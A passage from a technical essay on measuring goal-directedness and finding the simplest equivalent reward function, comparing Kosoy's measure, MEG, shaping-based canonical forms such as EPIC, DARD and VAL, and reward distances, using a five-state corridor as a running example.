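"At least as well" means with at least as much expected utility, measured by U under the beliefs ζ. K(π′) is the length of the competing policy's program. Since π does as well as itself, it is one of the competitors, but a shorter program may do equally well, so a policy gets no credit for being needlessly long.

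K(U) is the penalty for the goal's complexity. In this setting, the reward can depend on the agent's whole history of actions and observations but must lie between 0 and 1.

The remaining penalty, D_KL(ζ₀‖ζ), is for the agent's beliefs, ζ. It is a standard measure of how far one distribution is from another, here in bits. The Solomonoff prior, ζ₀, is a mixture of all environments that a program can compute, in which each extra bit of program length halves an environment's weight. The penalty is infinite if ζ rules out something that ζ₀ allows, so the observer can't treat the agent as certain that it is in the corridor.

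Suppose U takes 100 bits, the beliefs take 20, and the shortest program that does as well as π takes 5,000. Then π has a g of at least 4,880. Given this goal and these beliefs, specifying the behaviour still takes thousands more bits.

The solver from the first derivation does not rule this out. It turns a short goal into a short program for the optimal policy only if it can compute the agent's beliefs, and no program computes ζ₀. If the agent's beliefs are close to ζ₀, "the optimal policy for U and ζ" is a clear description, but no program can carry it out. Kosoy at first thought the definition would work only with a penalty for computation, but corrected this when she noticed that ζ₀ is uncomputable.

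In a discussion of the measure, a reader objected that the policy-copying reward still fits every deterministic policy. This reward is just the policy with a short wrapper, and any way of compressing the reward can compress the policy by the same amount, so the policy can never be much more complex than the reward. Kosoy agreed that this holds for such a reward and said this is why her measure rejects it.

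Kosoy's inequality supports this. If K(U) is about K(π), then setting π′ = π shows that g is about zero at most. A high score requires a different utility function that is much simpler than the policy. "Win at chess" may be one for a chess program, because the program's moves can't be read directly off the rules of chess, as they can off a reward that copies the policy. The objection shows that every policy has a useless explanation, but a policy scores high on Kosoy's measure only if it also has a useful one.

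The other problematic reward functions also fail the test. Under the zero reward, every policy does as well as π, including the shortest one, so g is at most a constant. If π is optimal for U, then every policy does at least as well as π under −U, so g is again at most a constant. Unlike the length of a planner–reward pair, this measure can distinguish a goal from its opposite.

Kosoy intended the penalty on beliefs to stop anyone from hiding the policy in the prior, but the formula as written seems to leave a gap. If the prior gives a weight of 1 − 2⁻ᵏ to any environment, however complicated, and the remaining 2⁻ᵏ to ζ₀, the penalty is at most k bits. So the observer can keep the goal simple and suppose the agent is nearly certain that its first departure from π will end all reward forever.

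With a discount of 0.9, a competitor must copy about 6.6 more moves of π for each extra bit of k. If π came from coin tosses, those moves add about 6.6 bits to the competitor's program, so g rises by about 5.6 for every bit used for beliefs. A random sequence of moves would then count as highly intelligent. Reversing the two distributions in D_KL would seem to fix this, because the penalty would then grow with the complexity of the environment.

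### The minimum inside the definition

Kosoy's definition doesn't mention equivalence classes, but the words "there is a utility function U" already take a minimum over each class. Fix the beliefs ζ. Which policies do at least as well as π depends only on the policy order, so two equivalent utility functions give exactly the same competitors. The length of the shortest competitor is then the same too. The only term that differs is K(U), and the shortest equivalent U gives the largest g:

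g = (shortest competitor) − (charge for beliefs) − min K(U′),

where U′ runs over all utility functions equivalent to U. The best score for π is the largest value of this over all beliefs and all classes.

The minimum is taken only over functions with rewards between 0 and 1. The corridor's sparse reward meets these limits, but the shaped one ranges from −0.8 to 2.0. Adding 0.8 to every reward and dividing the result by 2.8 brings it within the limits, provided that state 4 then gives a reward of 0.8/2.8, or about 0.29, at every step forever. Without those rewards, the agent would have a new reason to delay leaving. For a finite table, a short program can compute the right shift and scale, so the limits add at most a constant to the length of the shortest member.

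For example, a policy-copying reward function that gives −1 for every departure from the policy lies outside the limits. Adding 1 to every reward turns it into one that gives 1 for copying the policy, which lies within them.

A high g doesn't single out one goal. *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* (2023), Kosoy's overview of her research programme, rejects Armstrong and Mindermann's conclusion that behaviour alone can't reveal a utility function. But when a reader asked in the comments about her conjecture that the utility function is essentially unique, she agreed that it was false as stated. Setting the utility to zero after an action the agent never takes leaves the agent's policy optimal. In the corridor, the penalty of 100 for moving left from state 1 also left the policy optimal.

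Kosoy has described her aim as finding behaviour that scores well on the unknown utility function, rather than finding the function itself. This is trivial if the observed agent already behaves optimally, since one can copy it. The harder problem is to observe an agent with limited computing power and do better than it does on its own utility function.

### Prediction instead of length

*Measuring Goal-Directedness* leaves description length out altogether. Its measure, maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG), asks how well a utility function predicts what the agent does. The planner comes from a fixed family of noisy policies much like the Boltzmann-rational ones, with a single adjustable number β. The score is

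MEG_U(π) = max over β of E[Σ (log π_β(action) − log(1/number of actions))],

where the sum runs over the agent's decisions and the expectation is over what the agent really does. It is the improvement in prediction over guessing at random.

A mouse chooses between left and right, with cheese on one side, and goes towards the cheese 80% of the time. A utility function that rewards getting the cheese predicts this best when the policy π_β also goes there 80% of the time, which gives a score of 0.28 bits for the one decision. A mouse that always finds the cheese scores 1 bit, the maximum for a choice between two actions. In the corridor, an agent that walks from state 0 to the exit scores 4 bits with respect to the sparse reward, the same number of bits as a list of its four moves.

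The paper proves that replacing U with aU + b leaves the score unchanged for any b and any nonzero a. The proof requires only that the expected utility of every policy change by the same formula, from x to ax + b, so it also covers shaping and S'-redistribution, where a = 1. All members of a policy-order class therefore get the same score, and an observer who uses MEG does not need to take a minimum over the class or choose a representative.

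However, MEG covers a finite number of decisions, so shaping leaves a term γⁿΦ(sₙ) at the end. If the potential is the distance to the exit, this term is at most about 0.0001 after 100 moves.

The rule also allows *a* to be negative, which would reverse the policy order. A mouse that always avoids the cheese is therefore as goal-directed with respect to the cheese as one that always finds it. This follows from the definition, since β can be negative. The paper defends treating the two mice equally because the score measures how unlikely the result is to be an accident. For anyone who disagrees, it suggests giving the score a minus sign when the agent does worse than random.

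Two other propositions show that MEG is zero if the agent's actions can't affect the utility, and highest if the policy is the unique best or unique worst one. The zero reward therefore scores zero. The policy-copying reward gets the highest score for every deterministic policy, because MEG has no penalty for complexity.

The paper avoids this by letting the observer choose which variables the utility function may depend on, and leaving out the agent's actions. It gives penalising complicated utility functions as the alternative. Leaving out the actions doesn't help much in the corridor, because two successive positions reveal the move between them, so a utility function that can depend on the whole sequence of positions can still copy the policy.

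In one of the paper's experiments, the observer searches for a utility function with no penalty for its length. The environment is a grid of 4 by 10 squares with a cliff along one edge and a goal region of one to four squares. The table gives the scores of optimal policies in natural-log units, each about 1.44 bits.

| Squares in the goal region | MEG for the true reward | MEG for the best utility function found |
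|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37.8 | 34.3 |
| 2 | 21.4 | 32.1 |
| 3 | 16.8 | 33.6 |
| 4 | 18.9 | 35.4 |

A larger region is easier to reach, so reaching it is weaker evidence of a goal, and the score for the true reward mostly falls as the region grows. The search still gets a high score because it finds a narrower goal. The agent always heads for the nearest goal squares, and a utility function that rewards only those squares predicts the agent's path better than the true reward does. In the first row, the search did worse than the true reward, which suggests that it missed the best function. According to the paper, the algorithm guarantees only a lower bound.

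The three approaches differ in how they treat the troublesome rewards. For Kosoy's measure, the table assumes that π is optimal for the original reward and that the prior is fixed.

| Reward | Length of planner and reward | MEG | Kosoy's g |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | Near the minimum | Zero | At most a constant |
| Policy-copying | Near the minimum | Maximum, if the utility can depend on actions | At most a constant |
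| Original with its sign reversed | About the same as the original | Same as the original | At most a constant |

### Charging for computation

Although g does best in this table, it can give a low score to a program that plans very well. A reader of *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* raised this problem about ADAM, a measure of agency Kosoy proposes there, and it also applies to g. For example, a program might search through plans by brute force, with a number n that sets how far the search goes. Its length is about K(U) + K(n) plus a constant for the search. Since the program is one of its own competitors, its g is at most about K(n) plus that constant.

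A huge n can have a very short description. The Ackermann function grows so fast that even a small input gives a value far beyond any practical computation. A few extra bits can therefore specify an enormous amount of planning while hardly raising the score. Kosoy replied that she knew this and expected the version without computing limits to be only a toy model. A realistic model should penalize computation.

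She had already defined such a measure, C. It represents a policy or a reward function as a machine with finite memory, which a program constructs before it runs step by step. C combines five quantities: the length of the program, the time and memory it needs to construct the machine, and the time and memory the machine needs to run. Each quantity has its own weight, and the times enter as logarithms. A search through all strings of n bits takes about 2ⁿ steps, so with a weight of 1 its time adds about as much to C as storing an n-bit answer.

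If C replaces K in the definition of g, an ordinary program's policy can have a far higher C than its goal. For example, checking whether a chess game is won takes far less computation than choosing good moves. The definition still takes a minimum over equivalent utility functions, because the set of functions compared depends only on the policy order, but it now minimises C(U) rather than K(U).

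### Shaping as stored planning

Computing time matters for equivalence because a reward function can contain the results of planning. For example, one equivalent reward in the previous section gives zero for going right and penalties for going left. It is the sparse reward shaped by each state's value under optimal play, so an agent can act optimally by looking one step ahead and avoiding the penalties. With the sparse reward, it has to look four steps ahead from state 0. The penalties take 45 bits to describe instead of 11, but they save the agent this planning.

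A general programming language can shorten the penalties to the sparse reward plus a solver, but the solver then has to do the planning before the agent starts. Kosoy's C counts this preparation separately, so the way of writing the reward that minimises C depends on the weights given to storage, preparation and running time.

For g, the sparse reward is usually still the right choice. The measure counts the complexity of planning in the competing policies, and a utility function that contains the plan is more complex but doesn't change those policies. But an observer who wants a complete account of how an agent works must describe both a reward and a planner. The shortest reward may need a slow planner, while a longer equivalent reward may allow a fast one.

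The table shows how much this can matter by comparing four explanations of an agent that always goes right in a corridor of a thousand states. "Full planning" sweeps through all the moves 999 times, until the value of the exit has spread back to state 0. The "distance formula" adds the shaping term 0.9t − s + 99.9 from the first section to the sparse reward. The lengths exclude the planning algorithms themselves, which don't grow with the corridor. The steps are those needed to find the agent's move in every state.

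| Explanation | Length in bits | Steps | Length plus log₂ of steps | Length plus steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse reward, full planning | 19 | 1,996,002 | 40 | 1,996,021 |
| Distance formula, one step ahead | 79 | 1,998 | 90 | 2,077 |
| Table shaped by optimal values, one step ahead | at least 18,981 | 1,998 | 18,992 | 20,979 |
| Zero reward, full list of moves | 999 | 999 | 1,009 | 1,998 |

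The last two columns include the time penalties from Kt and KT. Under Kt, where the penalty is logarithmic, the sparse reward has the lowest total. The distance formula would have a lower total if each doubling of the time added more than about 6 bits instead of 1. Under KT, which counts every step in full, even the long table of optimal values has a total about 95 times smaller than the sparse reward's. All three rewards rank policies in the same order, so an observer who picks the shortest reward before looking for a planner can miss the best combination of the two.

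The observer should therefore minimise over the reward and the planner together:

min [length(p) + length(R′) + λ log₂ time(p, R′)],

where R′ can be any member of the class and λ is the price of doubling the time. If the agent's beliefs are unknown, they need a charge of their own inside the same minimum.

The planner can't be completely free, however. The zero reward with a list of moves, which is Armstrong and Mindermann's first pair, is the simplest in the last column of the table. It would be the simplest in the other column too if the language could shorten the list to "always right". One remedy is to fix a family of planners in advance, as MEG does with its single number β, so that the planner can't contain a copy of the policy. Choosing the family is itself a normative assumption in Armstrong and Mindermann's sense.

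Even then, length alone may not be enough to choose between two goals. A rich language can express "dislikes moving left" about as briefly as "wants to reach the exit", and both goals make going right the only optimal choice in every state before the exit. But a noisy agent that wants the exit makes fewer mistakes as it gets closer, while one that dislikes every left move equally makes mistakes at the same rate in all four states.

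The observer can combine both considerations by adding the length of each goal in bits to the number of bits needed to encode the agent's moves using that goal. Suppose the agent wants the exit, with β = 10, and the observer sees it equally often in each of the four states. The correct goal then saves about 0.025 bits per move compared with the best version of "dislikes moving left". If "dislikes moving left" were 10 bits shorter in the chosen language, the observer would need to see about 400 moves for these savings to make up the difference.

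## How can the simplest equivalent reward be found in practice?

An observer who has only a long version of a reward can look for a short one in two ways. They can apply a formula that maps every member of the class to the same representative, or search the class for the member with the shortest description. The corridor is a useful test for both methods because we already know that its simplest reward is the sparse one, which has one entry and takes 11 bits in the simple code.

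### Averaging the potential away

EPIC (Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison) is a distance between reward functions, and its first step puts each reward into a canonical form. Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*, define this form as

C(R)(s,a,s′) = R(s,a,s′) + E[γR(s′,A,S′) − R(s,A,S′) − γR(S,A,S′)],

where S and S′ are independent random states and A is a random action. Raising the potential of state s by 1 lowers the reward of every move out of s. It lowers the average reward for leaving s by nearly as much, so subtracting that average cancels the change. The average for s′ deals with the potential of s′ in the same way, and the last term removes a small constant that the other two leave behind.

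EPIC's form of the sparse reward has no zeros if we give every impossible move a zero in the original reward and treat all states and actions as equally likely. State 3 has ten combinations of action and next state, one of which has reward 1, so its average is 0.1. The average over all 50 combinations of state, action and next state is 0.02. The goal move therefore gets 1 − 0.1 − 0.9 × 0.02 = 0.882. Another 32 combinations get −0.018, and the remaining 17 get 0.072, −0.028 or −0.118. Even if we list only the ten possible moves and assume that 8 bits are enough for each value, EPIC's form takes 113 bits.

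The formula does not depend on which moves are possible. Gleave and colleagues intended this, since a move that is impossible in one environment may be possible in another. But it makes the result depend on entries that have no effect in the corridor. If "1 for entering state 4" is read as covering both actions in state 3 and impossible jumps to the exit from states 0, 1 and 2, the reward has a 1 in eight entries instead of one, and the goal move's value becomes 0.656 instead of 0.882. EPIC's form removes shaping but not S'-redistribution, so it gives different results for these two versions of the sparse reward.

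For a reward that a program has learned from data, the impossible entries may be nonsense. Wulfe, Ellis and colleagues (2022), in *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions*, give the example of a home robot that teleports across a room. No training data would contain such a move, so the learned reward for it is likely to be arbitrarily wrong. Their alternative, DARD (Dynamics-Aware Reward Distance), uses

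C(R)(s,a,s′) = R(s,a,s′) + E[γR(s′,A,S″) − R(s,A,S′) − γR(S′,A,S″)],

where S′ is now a state that can follow s, and S″ a state that can follow s′. The last term can still pair two states that never follow each other, but Wulfe and colleagues found that learned rewards were fairly insensitive to this.

With left and right equally likely, DARD's form of the sparse reward is 0.5 for the goal move, −0.5 for moving left from state 3 and zero for the other eight possible moves. That takes only 23 bits, but it isn't a description of the same goal. In *STARC*, Skalse and colleagues point out that DARD's correction isn't a shaping term, and say it is unclear whether the result keeps the policy order. In the corridor it doesn't. Under the sparse reward, moving back and forth between states 2 and 3 forever is worth nothing, and so is moving between states 1 and 2. Under DARD's form the first agent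 loses 0.5 on every second move, while the second still gets nothing. Applying the formula again also changes the goal move from 0.5 to about 0.70. (These figures use the same random action throughout the expectation. Choosing the action that leads to S′ separately gives 0.225 for the move from 2 to 3, and the loop between them still loses.)

When the formula is computed from a sample of moves, it may not remove even the shaping completely. *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity* (2025) analyses the "residual shaping" that remains because the sample lacks some of the moves needed for the averages.

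### Subtracting the value of a policy

Value-Adjusted Levelling, or VAL, is the canonicalisation from *STARC* mentioned earlier, which subtracts the value of a fixed policy π:

c(R)(s,a,s′) = E[R(s,a,S′) − V_π(s) + γV_π(S′)],

where S′ is the random next state in the actual environment. Shaping with Φ lowers V_π(s) by Φ(s), which cancels the shaping term. Taking the average over S′ removes any redistribution, including whatever someone wrote in the entries for impossible moves. The result always stays in the class, though its scale still depends on the scale of R.

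Let π toss a fair coin between left and right. Its values in states 0 to 3 are 0.275, 0.336, 0.472 and 0.712. Going right from state 3 then gets 1 − 0.712 = 0.288, and going left gets 0.9 × 0.472 − 0.712 = −0.288. The other states follow the same pattern:

| State | Right | Left |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.027 | −0.027 |
| 1 | 0.089 | −0.089 |
| 2 | 0.169 | −0.169 |
| 3 | 0.288 | −0.288 |

The two numbers in each row cancel because the policy's moves always average zero under its own VAL form. Eight entries take 91 bits, the same as the reward shaped by distance to the exit.

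Other policies give much shorter forms. If π always goes right, VAL gives zero for going right and the four earlier penalties for going left, which take 45 bits. If π always goes left, it never reaches the exit, so V_π is zero everywhere and VAL returns the sparse reward itself. But we could pick the always-left policy only because we knew the exit was on the right. If the exit were on the left, the same policy would give the longer form.

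VAL's main advantage is that it is easy to compute. Skalse and colleagues note that it works wherever one can sample moves and estimate V_π, for example with a neural network. The policy π is fixed, so computing VAL doesn't require finding an optimal policy.

### The smallest numbers

Another possible representative is the member whose rewards have the smallest sum of squares, called the minimal-L² form. (The L² norm is the square root of this sum, and the L¹ norm is the sum of absolute values.) The rewards reachable by adding potentials form a flat subset of the space of all rewards. This subset has exactly one point closest to the origin, so the representative is unique. Jenner, van Hoof and Gleave (2022), in *Calculus on MDPs*, derive a formula for the case where only shaping counts as equivalent. *STARC* contains a version that also removes redistribution. In the corridor, the two versions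 agree on every possible move because each action has only one outcome.

Jenner and colleagues treat states as points in a network and rewards as flows between them. The shaping term γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) is then a discounted version of a gradient. They define the divergence at a state as the total reward on moves out of it, minus γ times the total reward on moves into it. (The definition also allows each move and state to have a weight, which we set to 1.) The minimal-L² form is the one member of the shaping class with zero divergence everywhere, and

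R_min = R − grad Φ, with Φ = Δ⁻¹(div R),

where Δ is the operator that takes the gradient and then the divergence. The inverse exists if γ is below 1 and every state lies on some loop. The formula uses only possible moves and never leaves the class, which the paper presents as its advantage over EPIC and DARD.

For the corridor, solving these equations gives a reward of 0.080 for every step the agent spends at the exit, 0.018 for entering it and a penalty of between 0.018 and 0.034 for every other move. We can check this at state 3, where the two outgoing rewards, 0.018 and −0.034, add up to −0.016, which is 0.9 times the incoming reward of −0.018. The sum of squares falls from 1 to 0.018, but all ten possible moves now have a non-zero reward, so the description takes 113 bits again. Replacing one large reward with many small ones lowers the sum of squares but takes more bits in the simple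 code.

| Form | Differences it removes | Same policy order as the original | Non-zero entries among possible moves | Bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse reward, for comparison | – | Yes | 1 | 11 |
| EPIC | Shaping | Yes | 10 | 113 |
| DARD | Shaping | Not always | 2 | 23 |
| VAL, random policy | Shaping and redistribution | Yes | 8 | 91 |
| VAL, always right | Shaping and redistribution | Yes | 4 | 45 |
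| Minimal L² | Shaping, and redistribution in *STARC* | Yes | 10 | 113 |

The earlier bound on the length of a representative doesn't hold for a list of entries, so a unique form can still be long.

### Searching with a cost

The search by Jenner and Gleave, mentioned earlier, minimises a readability cost

J(R′), where R′(s,a,s′) = R(s,a,s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s),

over all potentials Φ. In a small environment, Φ is a table with one number for each state. In a large one it is a neural network, and gradient descent adjusts its weights. The search only needs to evaluate R, so it works on any learned reward, whatever kind of model computes it. Jenner and Gleave keep the scale fixed. With a cost based on the size of the rewards, a search that could also rescale them would simply shrink everything towards zero.

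One of Jenner and Gleave's cost functions favours sparse rewards, which leave a reader few non-zero entries to look at. They use the average of |r|, or of log(1 + |r|), rather than the number of non-zero entries. That number stays constant while an entry shrinks from 1 to 0.001 and drops only when the entry reaches zero, so it gives gradient descent no direction to follow. The absolute value is the usual substitute because its gradient is as large for a small entry as for a large one, so gradient descent can shrink the entry all the way to zero. The gradient of a square shrinks with the entry, which is why the minimal-L² form has so many small non-zero entries.

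Their other cost favours smooth rewards by applying the same two functions to the difference between the rewards for consecutive moves. On the walk out of the corridor, the sparse reward goes 0, 0, 0, 1 and then 0 at the exit, a total change of 2. The shaped reward goes 1.3, 1.2, 1.1, 2.0 and then 0, a total change of 3.1. A smooth reward may have no zeros, but a reader can follow its trend. Jenner and Gleave regard each cost as capturing one way a reward can be readable, and suggest showing users the best result for each.

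### The corridor as a linear program

With a table of potentials, minimising the sum of absolute rewards is a linear program, a type of problem that standard software solves exactly. Give each of the eight moves before the exit a bound u(s,a), fix Φ(4) = 0, and

minimise the sum of all u(s,a)
subject to −u(s,a) ≤ R(s,a,s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) ≤ u(s,a).

Minimising pulls each bound down to the absolute value of its reward. There are twelve unknowns, four potentials and eight bounds, and sixteen inequalities.

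The best potentials are the values of always going right, which again give the four penalties for going left. These penalties add up to 0.5878, less than the sparse reward's single entry of 1, so the sparse reward isn't the solution.

No other potentials give a smaller sum of absolute rewards. If we multiply the new reward for each left move by −1, and the new rewards for right moves in states 0 to 3 by −0.8, −0.62, −0.458 and 0.5878, then add the results, the potentials cancel and the sum is always 0.5878. None of these multipliers is larger than 1 in absolute value, so the absolute rewards must add up to at least 0.5878.

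Minimizing the L¹ norm fails here because the norm depends on the size of the entries as well as their number. It succeeds in a longer corridor. With n states before the exit, the penalties add up to 1.9 − 1.8 × 0.9ⁿ⁻¹, which is 0.94 for seven states and 1.04 for eight. With eight or more states, the penalties total more than the single reward of 1, so the program returns the sparse reward.

The logarithmic cost can rank the same two rewards differently at different scales. With an exit worth 1, the cost is 0.55 for the penalties and 0.69 for the sparse reward, so the penalties are simpler by this measure too. If we multiply all rewards by 10, the cost is 3.54 for the penalties and 2.40 for the sparse reward, so the sparse reward is simpler.

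The result also depends on how the program treats the exit. If the program also counts the two moves that stay at the exit and can choose Φ(4) freely, it sets Φ(4) to −1.11. This removes the reward for entering the exit and gives a reward of 0.111 for every step there. An agent that stays there forever collects the same total as before, but the sum over the table is now only 0.222. This version has two entries and takes 23 bits. It rewards being outside instead of getting outside, but ranks all policies in the same order.

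The corridor is small enough to minimise the number of nonzero entries exactly. In the sparsest member, the zero entries must determine all four potentials, since otherwise one could change the potentials, keeping those zeros, until another entry became zero. So one can choose four of the eight moves, set their rewards to zero, solve for the potentials wherever the choice determines them, and count the nonzero entries that remain. There are 70 choices, and the best leaves a nonzero reward only on the goal move. A corridor of a thousand states has about 10⁶⁰⁰ choices, so an observer has to rely on a substitute such as L¹.

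Whichever objective the search minimizes, the observer should measure the length of its result in the actual code. The observer can try several objectives, add VAL forms under a few policies, and keep the shortest result. In the five-state corridor, this would reduce the linear program's answer from 45 bits to 11 if the policies included always going left.

The same program can handle redistribution if it has a separate unknown for the reward of each outcome and keeps each action's average reward fixed, up to shaping. In the slippery version of the corridor, a reward of 1 for reaching the exit and a reward of 4 for a slip have the same average and use the same number of entries. If the program gives every outcome the same weight and the potentials stay at zero, the solution is the reward of 1, because a reward on the likelier outcome can be smaller and still give the same average.

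### Choosing among rewards that fit behaviour

The same kind of search can start from behaviour instead of a given reward. *Identifiability and Generalizability in Constrained Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2023) infers rewards from an expert's demonstrations and compares ways of limiting their size. Limiting the sum of absolute values produced rewards much closer to the expert's. The paper attributes this to sparsity: the limit favours rewards with few nonzero entries, and the expert's reward was of that kind. This limit would presumably help less if the expert's reward had many nonzero entries.

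For some kinds of simplicity, the simplest reward can be found exactly even in large problems. In *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning*, Shehab, Tercan and Ozay (2025) consider an agent with a deadline whose reward may change over time. They look for the reward that fits its policy with the fewest changes, citing Occam's razor as a reason to prefer it. Their algorithm works backwards from the deadline, extending each stretch of time for as long as one constant reward can explain the policy. When that fails, it records a change and starts a new stretch.

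Shaping keeps this greedy method from going wrong. The reward the method picks for one stretch determines how much the agent values each state at the end of the stretch before. If those values change by some amount D(s), adding D(s) − γE[D(S′)] to the reward at every step of the earlier stretch compensates exactly, and the reward stays constant over time. The method's early choices therefore never force an extra change later, and it finds the minimum in polynomial time.

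### What came back in the tests

Jenner and Gleave first tried their method on 10 × 10 grids. They shaped the reward using the random potential mentioned earlier, the distance to the goal, or minus that distance, and the results were equally good for each. The search also worked when the original reward wasn't sparse. In a second grid, the original reward favoured a diagonal path to the goal, so it had many non-zero entries. It was still simpler by their measure than the shaped versions, and the search found a reward similar to it.

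Learned rewards were harder to simplify. Jenner and Gleave trained some with adversarial inverse reinforcement learning (AIRL), which learns a reward by distinguishing an expert's moves from a learner's, and others from comparisons between runs. Both methods used artificial data generated from the original reward. After the search, the rewards learned from comparisons still looked very noisy, though the goal usually stood out a little more. The AIRL rewards differed from the original even more, and shaping couldn't remove the differences.

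Mountain car is a standard test in which a weak engine has to get a car out of a valley. It has infinitely many possible moves, so Jenner and Gleave plotted the reward over time during an expert's runs. They learned one reward from comparisons based on the true reward, and another from comparisons based on the true reward plus shaping by the optimal values, to imitate people who already reward progress. The search simplified both, especially the second, and worked better when it favored sparse rewards than when it favored smooth ones. Some noise remained in both learned rewards.

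Scoring only an expert's moves could make the reward look simpler by hiding the goal. In the corridor, shaping with the optimal values gives every move to the right a reward of zero. A search that scored only those moves could return a flat line, with a perfect score for both sparsity and smoothness, for any reward that makes going right optimal. Jenner and Gleave used small networks, and sometimes only linear functions, for the potential, which makes this less likely than it would be with a more powerful network.

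### What the remaining noise means

Noise that remains after the search could come from the learned reward or from a search that stopped too early. Jenner and Gleave have evidence for the first explanation. When they shaped the true mountain car reward with two linear potentials, the search recovered it exactly, apart from a constant shift. With a more complicated potential, the search still simplified the reward considerably. They conclude that the remaining noise probably reflects the learned reward's errors accurately. The evidence is weaker for noise that only a complicated potential could cancel, since a small network might miss it.

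Comparing the number of moves with the number of potentials also suggests that most of the noise should remain. A 10 × 10 grid has 460 possible moves, counting staying put as a move in each square, but only 100 potentials. If every move had independent noise of the same size, the best potentials would remove on average 100/460, or about 22%, of the noise's sum of squares. The remaining noise changes how the reward ranks policies in some environment.

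*Explaining Learned Reward Functions with Counterfactual Trajectories* (2024) argues for explaining a learned reward without simplifying it, because simpler representations can harm performance. This objection applies less to simplifying a reward by shaping, since a designer can train an agent on the original reward and use the simplified one only for inspection.

A wider class of transformations would remove more noise, though redistribution wouldn't help in a grid where every action has only one possible outcome, because it would only change the rewards for impossible moves. Optimality-preserving transformations would do much more, but they can hide real errors. Suppose a program learns the corridor's sparse reward with one mistake, a penalty of 0.3 for moving left from state 1. Shaping can't remove the penalty, because the penalty makes moving back and forth between states 0 and 1 worse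 than standing at the wall. Optimality-preserving transformations can remove it, since going right is optimal either way, and the search would then return the sparse reward with no sign of the mistake.

Now suppose someone opens a second exit in the wall beside state 0, also worth 1. From state 1, the new exit is worth 0.9 and the old one 0.81, so an observer using the cleaned reward would predict that the agent goes left. But the learned reward includes the charge, which reduces the value of going left to 0.6, so an agent trained on it goes right. The cleaned reward was accurate for the old corridor, but it left out noise that changes the agent's choice in the new one.

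Jenner and Gleave suggest that partial knowledge of the environment might justify a class between these two. *Calculus on MDPs* shows that knowing only which moves are possible adds very little. If we know that some moves are impossible, such as jumps between distant squares, we can ignore their rewards. On the possible moves, shaping is still the only bonus that leaves the optimal policies unchanged for every base reward and every environment that fits what we know. The proof assumes that whenever two states can follow the same state, different actions can lead to them. A designer who wants to simplify a reward further than shaping allows therefore needs to know something about the probabilities of the possible moves, or about which rewards are plausible.

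## What do distances such as EPIC and STARC add?

Two rewards are either equivalent or not, and a learned reward is almost never exactly equivalent to anything simple. For example, one mistaken penalty of 0.3 for moving left from state 1 is enough to put a reward outside the sparse reward's equivalence class. A distance measures how much two rewards differ, and it should be zero within a class and small for goals that nearly agree.

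Researchers built these distances to evaluate learned rewards. The older method is to train an agent on the learned reward and score its behaviour with the true one. Gleave and colleagues object that a poor score may only mean that the training failed, and that an agent can score well even when the learned reward is wrong. Suppose a user prefers state A to B and B to C, and a program learns a reward that ranks them A, C, B. The agent goes to A either way, so it scores well. If A later becomes unreachable, the agent goes to C, the state the user likes least.

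### Why subtracting two tables misleads

The obvious distance between two reward tables is the L² distance, the square root of the sum of their squared differences, but it doesn't reflect how the rewards order policies. Over the corridor's ten possible moves, the sparse reward is 2.64 from the shaped reward, which orders policies the same way, but only 2 from its own negative, which gives −1 for reaching the exit. If reaching the exit gives 0.01 in one table and −0.01 in the other, the distance shrinks to 0.02, although the two rewards still order every pair of policies oppositely, except for ties.

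The better distances share a recipe:

1. Canonicalise both rewards, using one of the forms from the previous section, so that shaping no longer matters.
2. Normalise each result by dividing it by its own size, so that scale no longer matters. (A reward that is zero everywhere stays as it is.)
3. Measure the distance between what remains.

The table shows the recipe applied to the corridor, with VAL under a random policy as the canonical form and the L² norm for the other two steps. Each row compares a reward with the sparse one.

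| Reward | Plain L² distance | Distance after the recipe |
|---|---|---|
| Shaped by distance to the exit | 2.64 | 0 |
| Exit worth 10 | 9 | 0 |
| Bonus of 0.1 for moving right | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Penalty of 0.3 for moving left from state 1 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Penalty of 100 for moving left from state 1 | 100 | 0.69 |
| Exit worth −1 | 2 | 2 |

The largest possible value in the last column is 2, which only exact opposites reach. The columns agree in the third and fourth rows by coincidence. Mathematicians call this kind of distance a pseudometric because it can be zero between two different objects.

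The smallest L² distance between any member of one class and any member of the other can't replace a comparison of canonical forms, because it is always zero. Positive scaling brings members of every class as close to the zero reward as one likes. Gleave and colleagues avoided this by fixing one of the two rewards, minimizing over the other's class, and dividing by the fixed reward's distance from the class of the zero reward. They call the result NPEC and used it as a baseline. It isn't symmetric in general, and computing it requires a search. In one test the search took 31 hours and still gave a distance of 0.58 between two equivalent rewards.

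### EPIC and correlation

EPIC starts with the canonical form that averages the potential away, and then combines the other two steps by using a correlation. Its distance is

D = √((1 − ρ)/2),

where ρ is the Pearson correlation between the two canonical rewards over some chosen distribution of moves, the coverage distribution. The distance is 0 when the canonical rewards rise and fall together perfectly, about 0.71 when they are uncorrelated and 1 when they are opposites. Correlation doesn't change when one multiplies a variable by a positive number or adds a constant, so EPIC ignores scaling and constant shifts as well as shaping. In *STARC*, Skalse and colleagues show that it equals half the L² distance between the normalised forms, provided that the coverage distribution matches the one used for the averages.

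Gleave and colleagues first checked EPIC on a 3 × 3 grid. The distance between a sparse reward and a rescaled, shaped version of it was 0. The distance between two other rewards, "path" and "cliff", was 0.27, although they have the same optimal policy when every move works as intended. Their optimal policies differ once the agent can slip, because a detour away from the cliff is then better under the second reward. Someone who only watched trained agents on the non-slippery grid would have missed this difference.

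The most informative test in "Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions" uses a maze in which a simulated point has to get round a wall. Gleave et al. learned rewards in four ways, measured each one's distance from the true reward, and trained new agents on each, both in the original maze and in one with the wall moved. The returns below are calculated with the true reward and are negative, so values nearer zero are better.

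| Reward | EPIC, random moves | EPIC, expert's moves | EPIC, mixture | Return, same maze | Return, new maze |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 | −5.2 | −6.6 |
| Learned from reward labels | 0.036 | 0.034 | 0.026 | −5.5 | −6.3 |
| Learned from comparisons | 0.069 | 0.100 | 0.057 | −5.6 | −5.0 |
| AIRL, state only | 0.572 | 0.520 | 0.404 | −27.3 | −22.7 |
| AIRL, state and action | 0.776 | 0.930 | 0.894 | −30.7 | −29.0 |
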